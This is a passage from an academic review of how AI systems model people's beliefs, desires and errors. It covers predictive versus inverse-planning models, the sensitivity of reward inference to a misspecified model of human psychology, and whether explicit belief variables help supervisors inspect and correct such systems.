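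A predictive model can show researchers where their explicit model is wrong. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models this way, to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable. If a belief–desire model of shoppers scores 0.60 and a predictive model scores 0.45 (lower is better), the designer knows that the belief–desire model is missing some regularity in the shoppers' behaviour. It might be a desire that the designer overlooked or a habit of taking whatever is at eye level.

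### People as short programs

Predictive models can be small enough for people to read. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, which describes a person's behaviour as a short computer program. It treats people as following scripts, as a server does when asking a customer about milk.

ROTE gives a language model a record of what someone has seen and done. The language model writes many short Python programs that might have produced that behaviour. ROTE then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, just as inverse planning weighs possible beliefs and desires.

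Each program predicts one action at each step. To allow for slips, ROTE gives that action a high probability and divides the rest among the others. Suppose there are six possible actions and the predicted one gets 0.9, leaving 0.02 for each of the others. A player in a grid moves right four times. One program, "go right until you reach a wall", predicts all four moves. Another, "walk round a square with sides of three steps", predicts the first three moves and then a turn. The fourth move favours the first program by 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1. ROTE can also replace programs that do badly with new ones. It predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the most probable programs.

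Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with AutoToM, which uses the belief–desire approach, and with asking a language model directly for the next action. AutoToM has a language model suggest what someone might believe and want, then uses inverse planning to work out which action would follow. The researchers ran all three methods with several language models, and the table gives each method's best accuracy, as the share of actions predicted correctly. The last column gives the accuracy expected from picking an action at random.

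| Whose actions | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scripted agents in a grid, several steps ahead | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| People in the same grid, several steps ahead | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Simulated helpers doing household chores, one step ahead | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

ROTE clearly did best. But AutoToM was close to guessing in every row, and with two of the three language models it scored exactly zero, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to produce a usable prediction. AutoToM depends on the language models to suggest sensible beliefs and goals, and these models were small by current standards, with 8 to 16 billion parameters. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, inverse planning with hand-written hypotheses matched people's judgements closely. So ROTE's better results show that its method is more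 robust with weak language models, but they are poor evidence that people's beliefs and desires don't help to predict them.

The human data also favoured ROTE. Jha and colleagues recruited ten players and asked each to act out ten scripts the researchers had written, such as patrolling the grid clockwise, moving up and down between the walls, or carrying a green block to a corner. It isn't surprising that short programs describe people who are following short instructions, but someone choosing a flat or deciding whether to call her brother isn't following a script like these.

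Another 25 people watched the first twenty steps of a game and predicted the next five. Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's average accuracy as human-level, but the results varied by task. ROTE did better than people on some repetitive patterns, such as walking up and down. People did much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They were also better at recognising a clockwise patrol, even though that is a repetitive pattern too. The human predictors had seen three extra games as practice, which gave them some advantage.

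Scripts can also express beliefs and desires. One of the hand-written agents finds the shortest path to a blue block, picks it up and takes it to another blue block. This is a program, but most people would say that the agent wants to bring the blue blocks together. Another agent patrols the corners while avoiding coloured blocks because it "believes" that touching them carries a penalty. ROTE does not require every explanation to contain a belief and a desire, but it can still write programs with goals and memories like these whenever they help to predict behaviour.

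That flexibility has practical advantages. Once ROTE has found a good program, it can rerun it with very little computation, whereas AutoToM has to infer beliefs and goals again at each step. A designer can also read the program, and the programs transfer to some extent. When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a different grid, ROTE reused its programs and still predicted better than the other methods, though less accurately than in the original grid.

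### Starting from a theory

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang found that a network can predict people better if it starts with a theory and then learns where the theory is wrong. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), they first trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model, using examples the model generated. They then trained the network further on human answers until its predictions of other people's answers stopped improving.

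One of their tests is the number game, in which a hidden computer program produces some numbers between 1 and 100 and people judge which others it might produce. If it produces 60, 80, 10 and 30, most people expect 20 but not 53. The Bayesian model weights 5,084 possible rules, such as "multiples of 10" or "numbers from 50 to 60", by how plausible each rule is and how well it fits the numbers produced.

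After training on 100,000 artificial examples, the network imitated the Bayesian model almost perfectly. Lake and colleagues then trained it on human answers for 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 new sets. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on the human answers. The network trained in both stages also predicted best in three other tests, which involved logical rules, simple categories and made-up instructions, and the network trained only on human answers came last in each.

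In the number game, the Bayesian theory also failed to account for how easily people notice different rules. When the program produces 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives the most weight to "multiples of 6", a rule people mostly overlook or find unconvincing. After the second stage of training, the hybrid gave much more weight to rules that are easier to notice, such as "even numbers" and "numbers ending in the same digit".

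Much of this improvement was possible without a network. Lake and colleagues also fitted a more flexible version of the Bayesian model to the human answers, keeping the same rules but giving it more than half a million adjustable parameters. This achieved about four fifths of the hybrid's gain in log-likelihood over the original model, so the original's main problem was that its assumptions were too rigid. Lake and colleagues could do this only because the number game has an unusually simple Bayesian model. For most such models, the calculation would be impractical.

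These theories are about how people learn concepts, not about belief and desire, but the same method could start from an inverse planner. Designers would generate many imaginary people with known beliefs and desires, train a network to predict what they do, and then correct it with data on real behaviour. The network would first predict that someone who wants coffee and thinks the café is open will probably walk there. It would then learn from the real data that many people walk there even when they know it is closed.

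Training on behaviour in the second stage could also erase some of what the network learned in the first. This training rewards only better predictions, so the network could stop representing desires separately from habits, unless the designer made every prediction pass through explicit beliefs and desires. It might get better at predicting that a person will walk to the café while no longer representing whether the person wants coffee. A value learner needs that information, and the accuracy of the predictions would not reveal that it had been lost.

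### Familiar experiments and new ones

Oh and Gobet's main result is about how predictive models perform on experiments they weren't trained on. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On familiar experiments with new participants, size hardly mattered. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. The eight models they could compare most fairly all scored between 0.51 and 0.54.

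On eighteen new experiments, the same eight models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and the larger ones were clearly better. The best language model without the extra training lost to all fourteen trained models on familiar experiments, but to only three on new ones. With 14 billion parameters, it had a size advantage over most of them. Still, a designer who had seen only the results on familiar experiments would not have known that most of the trained models would fail to beat it on new ones.

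More of the same data would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants from the same experiments, the models improved a little less than the time before. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but did not test this. If they are right, a company with records of a billion purchases may predict the next purchase very well but have little idea how its customers would react to losing their jobs.

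Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a similar weakness in Centaur. They used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. People sort cards by colour, shape or number, and work out the rule from feedback on each card. The rule then changes without warning. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the test by itself, it stuck to old rules much more than people do, and it also abandoned correct rules more often.

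This result is compatible with the success with magic carpets, because a magic carpet changes the wording of a familiar problem, while the card test requires a person to notice that a rule no longer works. Whether a situation is new to a model depends on what the model has learned to represent. Explicit theories can also fail in new situations, as the specialised model of Maggie's farm did when the game gained a third option. They transfer well only if what the theory holds constant also stays constant in people.

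Beliefs and desires often meet this condition when someone learns a new fact. Miriam, for example, still wants to avoid the flu after she learns that she is already immune. The condition fails when the situation changes how people choose, for instance because they are tired or frightened, or because the other nurse describes the vaccine. In these cases, a large predictive model trained on data from many tired and frightened people will probably predict better.

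Jha and colleagues found some support for matching the model to the situation. When they forced ROTE to describe behaviour as a strict sequence of states, it did no worse on the scripted agents, but much worse on the helpers doing household chores. The helpers had to search for objects they couldn't see, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning might suit such cases better. People at home often have to search in the same way. A man who opens three kitchen cupboards in a row is easy to predict if you know that he wants a plate and doesn't know where the plates are.

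A large language model may make this prediction too, because it was trained on many explanations of what people want and think. Larger models may transfer better partly because they have learned more from such explanations, although Oh and Gobet do not test this. If that is right, larger models would be using something like beliefs and desires.

None of these studies compares a model like Centaur with a well-made inverse planner on the same people just after those people have learned something new. The café would make a fair test. Researchers could train both models on several months of mornings when it was open, then close it and tell only half of the regular customers. The inverse planner should predict from the first morning that the customers who were told will go elsewhere for coffee and that the others will walk to the locked door. If the purely predictive model did equally well that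 morning, there would be little reason left to think that forecasting people in new situations requires explicit beliefs and desires. If it took a week to catch up, an assistant that relied on it would have been wrong on the first morning, when its user most needed to hear that the café was closed.

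## What happens when the assumed psychology is wrong?

An inverse planner can predict who will walk to a locked café only if its assumptions about how people choose are roughly right. A purely predictive model learns people's errors along with the rest of their behavior. A belief–desire model needs an explicit account of those errors so that it can distinguish actions that reflect what a person wants from mistakes. No designer will get that account exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in it distorts the values the model infers.

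### A doughnut on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues explain Alice's lapse on the way to the vegetarian café by *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward that is d steps away counts for

value now = reward / (1 + k × d)

where k sets how impatient the person is. The value falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, and still prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

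Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 to Alice, a doughnut is worth 5, and k is 1. One doughnut shop is three steps from her home. The café is six steps away in another direction, and the road to it passes a second, identical doughnut shop after four steps. At home, she values the nearest doughnut at 5/4 = 1.25 and the café at 10/7, or about 1.43, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second shop, she values the doughnut at 5 and the café, two steps further on, at about 3.33, so she goes in.

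An observer who knows how Alice discounts can use this walk to put bounds on how much she values the café. She passed up the nearest doughnut, so the café must be worth more than 1.75 times as much to her as a doughnut. She gave in at the second shop, so the café must be worth less than 3 times as much.

No constant rate of discounting could produce this walk. If Alice gave up a doughnut three steps away for a lunch six steps away, she would certainly give up a doughnut in front of her for a lunch only two steps away. A learner that assumes a constant rate therefore has to treat one of her choices as noise. A learner that assumes the right kind of discounting but the wrong k makes a milder error. If it sets k at 0.5, it will correctly infer that she prefers the café to a doughnut, but it will be overconfident that the café is worth between 1.6 and 2 times as much.

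Evans and colleagues compared their model's explanations with people's. Participants who had seen the agent choose the café on earlier outings rated temptation as the best explanation for why it chose the doughnut this time. Participants who knew nothing about the agent more often wrote that it did not know about the nearer shop, or that it liked the second one better. In another experiment, 54% of 50 people judged that an agent who had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once preferred the café, close to the model's 59%. But the margin of error was seven points, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

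Comparing the model's inferences with people's judgments shows only that the two agree, and people may misjudge a stranger's tastes in the same way as the model. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is one of their priorities.

### Errors that give people away

Researchers need to know the true reward function to check whether a learner has inferred the right one. With real people, they would have to infer it from behaviour or self-reports, which requires a theory of human error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) avoided this circularity in *Human irrationality* by simulating people. They created eight kinds of imperfect planner, including people who overestimate their control over events, people who are too optimistic and people who look only a few steps ahead. They then calculated how much probability a learner would give to the true reward function.

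In one study, a learner that knew exactly how a person erred could make better inferences about that person than about a perfectly rational one. This was true for seven of the eight kinds of error, although the researchers had expected irrational people to be harder to read. The benefit depended on the strength of the error, and extreme versions often made inference worse.

Rational people with different wants often do the same thing. In one simulated grid, a small reward is close by and a larger one lies beyond a hole. A rational walker makes the detour to the larger reward whether the small one is worth 1 or nothing, so the route doesn't show which. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything. A learner that knows the walker is short-sighted can therefore tell the two cases apart.

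Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven steps ahead, and 50% when the driver planned only three. The short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if its reward function gave enough weight to speed, while the far-sighted driver merged politely under all four reward functions.

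A learner that wrongly assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can end up worse off than if it had learned nothing. Suppose a person can walk to a nearby reward worth 1 to them or a distant one worth 4, but they look only four steps ahead, so they don't see the distant reward and take the near one. The learner starts out treating it as equally likely that the distant reward is worth 4 or 1 to this person. With β = 1, and ignoring the effort of walking, a Boltzmann-rational person would take the near reward with probability 0.05 if the distant one were worth 4, and 0.5 if it were worth 1. The probability the learner gives to the true value, 4, therefore falls from 50% to 9% after one walk and to below 1% after two.

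In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating people who made systematic errors as Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the errors themselves. But the learner's model didn't have to be perfect. A learner that assumed the right kind of error at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. So did a learner that modelled short-sightedness as steep discounting when the person was ignoring everything beyond a fixed distance. This is encouraging for folk psychology, which can describe someone as "short-sighted" or "overconfident" but can't measure how strong the tendency is.

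### How fast does the damage grow?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one about a learner that picks the single reward function under which the observed actions are most probable. The paper measures the error in the learner's model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's actions.

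The alarming result applies when actions vary continuously, like the settings of a dial. For any assumed model and any finite set of observations, a person could differ from the model by as little as you like in every situation, and have exactly the observed actions as their most likely ones, yet have a reward function very far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two would be more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate reward functions.

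For example, a learner's only data might be that a woman set her heating to 19.2, 20.7 and 21.4 degrees. If the dial happened to catch at exactly those settings, this would hardly affect how she uses it overall, because they are three points among infinitely many. But it could completely distort the learner's estimate of what she likes, which is based on those points alone. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, because the person's quirks would have to coincide with the data.

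The reassuring result needs two conditions. One reward function must fit the person's behaviour best, and the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the numbers that define the reward. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns them back to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the human model

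where c measures how strong the concavity is. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that even some simple navigation tasks violate the second condition.

The limit on the squared distance from the true reward is proportional to the error in the human model, so halving that error reduces the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on the model's error when the learner has the wrong discount factor. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this limit is about 7.3. Even a model that gave all four actions equal probability would have an error of at most ln 4, or about 1.4.

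The experiments are therefore more informative than the formula. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a network to imitate their combined play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from such flights. It first assumed a nearly perfect player, and the researchers then gradually made its model of the player more like the real ones. Its estimates of the position steadily improved, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

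This was a fairly easy test, because the learner had to infer only one number and the researchers moved its model straight towards the truth. A designer improving a model of real people does not know their true psychology. Correcting one error can make the inferred reward worse if another error had been cancelling it out. For example, a learner may overestimate both how much a man likes his gym and how lazy he is. If the designer corrects only the laziness, the learner will predict too many visits.

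### What a wrong discount rate can hide

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which mistakes the standard human models can tolerate under two tests. The weaker test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one. The stricter test requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

A learner that assumes perfect rationality fails both tests if that assumption is at all wrong. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice passes the weaker test as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and sometimes takes each of the others. It passes the stricter test only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, but its value for β can be wrong. The man with the chocolate allergy doesn't meet even the weaker test's condition if he usually buys the chocolate at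 the checkout.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, or to a wrong assumption about how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that if the discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 means that they are exact opposites. In 2022, they had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function.

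A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the learned reward function. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.91 per day, and the person's real factor is 0.90. If borrowing money gains 91 points of reward today and loses 100 tomorrow, the loan is worth nothing at the assumed factor, since 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. The learner can therefore add these rewards for borrowing to any reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. At the real factor, the loan is worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1 point, or 1,000 points if both amounts are multiplied by a thousand. The learner has no evidence against the larger amounts, because they also cancel out at the assumed factor. But an assistant that acted on this reward function with the correct discount factor would urge the person to borrow.

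The result about outcomes matters even more for a belief–desire model, because people plan based on the outcomes they expect. Even a learner that represents beliefs loses the guarantee in the same way if it is slightly wrong about what a person believes an action will lead to.

Skalse and Abate raise several objections to Hong and colleagues' reassuring result. More than one reward function usually fits a person's behaviour equally well, and it is unclear how often the concavity condition holds. They also reject the way the result measures distance between reward functions. A reward function that gives tea 0.01 and coffee −0.01 is numerically very close to one that gives tea −0.01 and coffee 0.01, but choosing tea maximises the first and choosing coffee maximises the second.

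These objections are sound, but the two pairs of results are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward functions could differ only in a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function in their worst cases, including ones with enormous gains and losses that cancel out. They note that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward function remains among them. A designer who assumes that nobody values borrowing at 91,000 points has ruled out the loan example. Like economists' anchor actions, this is an assumption about what people want, and it can protect against errors in the account of how they choose.

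### The peanuts she did not see

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

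Suppose a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets because she didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she saw both will wrongly count the cheaper packet as one she rejected, and infer that she prefers the one she bought. If it knew that she had seen only one packet, it could not infer from the purchase which she preferred.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues gave the person and the robot different lists of possible routes across a grid containing lava. The worst errors occurred when the person hadn't thought of the best route and the robot's list left out some routes the person had considered. For example, a person might think of only two routes, both bad, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that route and several better ones, but not the other bad one, the chosen route is the worst on the list. The robot then infers that the person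 enjoys lava and long walks, which is the opposite of the truth. The average loss in this class of cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the others.

Some mistakes about options did no harm on average. If the person would choose the same route from the real list of options as from the assumed one, each case in which the mistake hurts is balanced by a case, with the lists swapped, in which it helps. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should lean towards assuming that people had many options. This would make the worst class of error rarer, but it is also the assumption that failed in the peanut example. Asking the shopper whether she had seen the other packet would be safer.

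### Seeing the world in different terms

The shopper could have recognised the cheap packet if she had looked at it. Sometimes a person lacks the concept needed to recognise an option. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) describe someone who has no concept of a bike lane and stands in one while waiting to cross a road. An observer who assumes that everyone has this concept might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

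In Rane and colleagues' main example, a woman wants coffee from a small bakery in a courtyard. She can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building, but she treats all buildings as obstacles and goes to a fast-food place instead. They call such a simplified picture of a situation a *construal*. Their learner infers the construal together with the reward function, as inverse planning infers a belief together with a desire.

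Rane and colleagues tested this learner on mazes in which some blocks had lighter squares, called notches, that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the walker did not understand notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A learner that inferred only rewards counted the visits and confidently chose the wrong goal, while the learner that also inferred the construal chose the right one.

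A hundred people watched the same walks, and 70% got the hard case right, compared with at least 98% in each of the other three scenarios. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the fuller model and at 0.76 with the model that inferred only rewards. These correlations come from only four scenarios. The experimenters also asked participants directly whether the walker knew about the notches, and that question pointed them towards the explanation.

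The researchers gave the learner only two construals to choose from, but a person could divide up a real street in countless ways. A system may therefore use the categories of belief and desire correctly and still misread someone, because it describes her beliefs and desires in terms that are not hers. It might record that a gardener wants to get rid of the weeds, when she thinks of half of those plants as food for butterflies.

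### Can a system learn the errors from data?

Designers could let a neural network discover human errors instead of listing them in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, they concluded that learning the biases is difficult without prior knowledge of them. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that what people want can't be distinguished from how they err on the basis of behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues report that the method had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann-rational choice, and that Shah's team attributed this to the neural network being less precise than exact planning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a better network could achieve with some prior knowledge of the biases.

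Language models can now supply part of that help, because they have read a great deal about human biases. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use one to judge which human ratings to trust. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score 1 − score 2)))

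Normally β is the same for every comparison. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced the rater's choice, and then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a rating with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. When training starts with the two scores equal, β determines how strongly each rating pushes them apart. One trusted rating then counts for about as much as 55 suspect ones.

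Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that tend to trigger biases. One describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, but the first can't be more likely than the second. They simulated raters who often preferred the biased answer, and trained a language model on those ratings. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

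| Share of ratings that favoured the biased answer | Unbiased answers after training with a fixed β | Unbiased answers after training with an adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Three quarters | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| Five sixths | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better when three quarters of the ratings were biased. This fits Skalse and Abate's result, since changing β for all ratings at once mostly stretches or shrinks the scores without reordering the answers. The adjustment works because it treats some ratings differently from others.

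The result also depends on how accurately the judge detects bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was at least 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which the judge was little better than chance, the difference was one percentage point or less. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently wrong, and used labelled answers to choose k and θ. The system therefore relied on some human judgments about what counts as a bias.

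Those verdicts are easy to defend for Linda, because probability theory settles the question, but harder to defend for the sunk cost fallacy, which is also in the test questions. A man who sits through the second half of a dull concert because he paid for the ticket may be making a mistake, or he may dislike waste and think it rude to leave. A system that discounts his choice assumes he is making a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-running psychological research has found them to be less rational. That research can show that people fall into a pattern, but it can't always show that they would want a machine to correct it.

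Lowering β also treats a biased rating as if it carried almost no information. In Chan and colleagues' study, a learner that understood how short-sighted walkers erred could infer more about their wants than about those of rational walkers. A system that discounted the short-sighted walkers' choices would lose that information.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Errors can also change as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. A recommender that treats each early choice as evidence of a settled taste will overrate the genres she was only trying out.

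If she chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way, based on estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time, the observer can use a simple method. It records the share of her choices that went to each option, p, and calculates

estimated reward = (1/β) × (ln p − the average of ln p over all options)

Suppose that in 100 evenings she watches 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries. With β = 1, the estimates are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. If all ten documentaries were early experiments, the documentary estimate is too high. Over more evenings, the experiments make up a smaller share of the total and the estimates approach her real tastes. This takes longest when she rarely chooses some of the genres.

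The guarantee holds only if she keeps learning. Someone who watches one bad documentary and never tries another may be wrong about documentaries for life, and a system that counted her choices would repeat her mistake. A belief–desire model could at least represent the possibility that she believes she would hate documentaries but would enjoy the right one. But nothing in her behaviour would confirm this until somebody persuaded her to watch one.

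### Crude psychology or folk psychology?

In most of these examples, the learner fails because the psychology it assumes is too simple, and an ordinary observer would suggest what to add. The shopper didn't see the cheap packet, the woman didn't know the building was unlocked, and Alice couldn't resist the doughnut. These failures are evidence against models that leave out inattention, ignorance and temptation, and a reason for designers to use more of folk psychology.

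Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to very broad classes of rules for turning rewards into behaviour, whether or not the rules mention beliefs, so the problem isn't specific to folk psychology either. A neuroscientific account of choice with a slightly wrong discount factor would face the same problem. A purely predictive model avoids it only because it doesn't infer a reward function.

Folk psychology doesn't supply numbers such as k or the discount factor, and published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. It also misses some of the errors people make. Few would guess without experiments that Miriam's answer about the vaccine depends on how the nurse words the same figures, so designers have to add such effects from psychological research. They may also need to add intention, since none of Chan and colleagues' eight planners sticks to a plan out of commitment,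 whereas the students in the restaurant game did.

A learner can partly protect itself by considering several accounts of how a person errs. Suppose it starts out thinking that the walker who doesn't see the distant reward is equally likely to be short-sighted or Boltzmann-rational. After one walk to the near reward, its confidence in the truth falls from 50% to 41%, instead of to the 9% it would reach if it considered only Boltzmann-rationality. After ten such walks, its confidence is back to almost exactly 50%, because a Boltzmann-rational person would hardly ever take the near reward ten times in a row, whether or not they valued the distant one. The learner has inferred that the walker is short-sighted, so the walks are no evidence of how they value the distant reward. It could then tell the walker that the reward is there and see which way they go.

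## Do explicit beliefs and desires make a system easier to oversee?

A learner that tells the walker about the distant reward is acting on an estimate of what the walker knows. If the learner stores that estimate as a separate variable, a human supervisor can inspect it. Suppose a café assistant's screen shows an 80% probability that a customer wants coffee and an 82% probability that the customer thinks the café is open. A supervisor who knows that the customer helped put up the "closed" sign this morning can see that the second figure is wrong and lower it. She can also ask what a different customer, who hasn't heard that the café is closed, would do if the owner texted them the news.

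Each of these benefits needs its own evidence. A person can read a variable that has no effect on what the system does. Correcting the variable helps only if the system then behaves differently. Asking what would happen if a belief changed is harder still, because the answer has to match what the customer would do. A system doesn't need explicit beliefs and desires to be readable, since ROTE's short programs are readable too.

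### Forcing predictions through beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a neural network meant to offer all of these benefits and tested it on simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians move around a map with 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed tastes and may believe that up to five places are closed, although all are open. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's tastes, then picks a place in it that the pedestrian believes is open. The pedestrian walks there by a fairly short route.

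The network receives ten of a pedestrian's past trips, five recent trips and the current path so far. From the past trips, it estimates the pedestrian's desires as 24 numbers that measure how much they favour each place. It then compares past and recent trips to estimate the pedestrian's beliefs as another 24 numbers, the probabilities that they think each place is open. For example, someone who has stopped going to their usual noodle bar may think it has closed.

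The last part of the network predicts the destination from those 48 numbers and an encoding of the current path:

P(destination) = f(24 desires, 24 beliefs, current path)

The estimates of desire and belief are the bottleneck, because whatever the network has learned about a pedestrian from earlier trips can affect the prediction only through them. The researchers compared this network with a matched model that has the same inputs and also learns to estimate desires and beliefs, but can use its encodings of the earlier trips directly in its predictions.

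The table shows how often each method's first choice of destination was correct for patterns of false belief that did not occur in training. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

| Method | Half the path | Whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent past destination | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Matched model without the bottleneck | 28.5% | 43.6% |
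| Bottleneck model | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Inverse planner that knows how pedestrians walk | 34.0% | 94.4% |

The bottleneck model beat the other networks but scored only 51.9% on whole paths, which is low given that each path ends at the destination. The networks average over every point on the path, which reduces the influence of the last one. The inverse planner models pedestrians as taking short routes, and it almost always gets the destination right.

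The bottleneck model's lead over the matched model also disappeared when Doering and colleagues retrained each model five times. On familiar patterns of belief, the matched model averaged 25.3% and the bottleneck model 19.6%. When the simulator produced many more false beliefs, the two were about level. The researchers conclude only that the bottleneck model remains competitive. A designer therefore needs a reason other than accuracy to choose a bottleneck.

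### How well can a supervisor read the beliefs?

The network's belief estimates were right for 76% of places. A model that always answered "open" would have done better, because pedestrians believed that about 86% of places were open.

A more useful measure is the F1 score for places the pedestrian believes are closed. It combines the share of these places that the network finds (recall) with the share of its "closed" verdicts that are correct (precision):

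F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network scored 33%. A model could get this score by finding half of the places a pedestrian thinks are closed and being right about a quarter of the places it flags. Always answering "open" scores zero, and always answering "closed" scores about 24%, so the network had learned something. But a supervisor who relied on it would get a lot of false alarms. With many more false beliefs in the data, the score rose to about 52%, which suggests a shortage of examples was part of the problem.

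The score had reached 40% early in training, then fell as the network got better at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues attribute the fall to training that increasingly favoured the destination over the beliefs. A variable labelled as a belief can therefore become a less accurate guide to beliefs during training.

### What happens when someone edits them?

To test the desire estimates, the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated tastes with those of someone who wanted only one category, such as food, and left everything else unchanged. On average, this raised the total probability the network gave to places in that category by 34 percentage points. A milder replacement, averaged from the network's own estimates, raised it by about 15 points. So a supervisor who corrects a desire in this network can expect its prediction to shift noticeably in the right direction.

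Editing beliefs had much less effect. Halfway along the path, the researchers edited the network's estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs to say that the actual destination was closed and similar places were open. The destination's predicted probability fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulator walks to a place they believe is closed. Even for a model that gave all 24 places the same probability, that would have been a fall of 4.2 points. The result for familiar pedestrians also became statistically borderline when the researchers counted each pedestrian's trips as a single observation.

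One reason may be that the simulated pedestrians never change their minds on the way. None of the network's training examples show someone heading for the noodle bar and then hearing that it is closed, so the network has had little chance to learn that such news matters more than the direction the person is walking. But a café assistant would need to predict what its user will do next in just this situation.

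Doering and colleagues also gave the simulated pedestrians the same edited beliefs or desires and checked whether the edited network predicted where they chose to go. The network's top prediction was correct 6% to 22% of the time, depending on the type of edit and how common false beliefs were. Its five most probable places included the right one 33% to 47% of the time, compared with 21% for five places picked at random. The edited predictions therefore carry some information about what pedestrians would do, but not enough to use for planning.

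Removing the belief estimates changed the accuracy of the destination predictions by less than one percentage point, while removing the desires reduced it far more. Few places were falsely believed to be closed, so beliefs seldom made a difference. The researchers reply that the belief estimates are meant to let people explore what would happen if a belief changed, which is impossible with a model that lacks them. That is a fair reason to keep the estimates, but it makes the weak response to edits a more serious problem than it would seem from the accuracy figures.

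### Pedestrians who really have beliefs and desires

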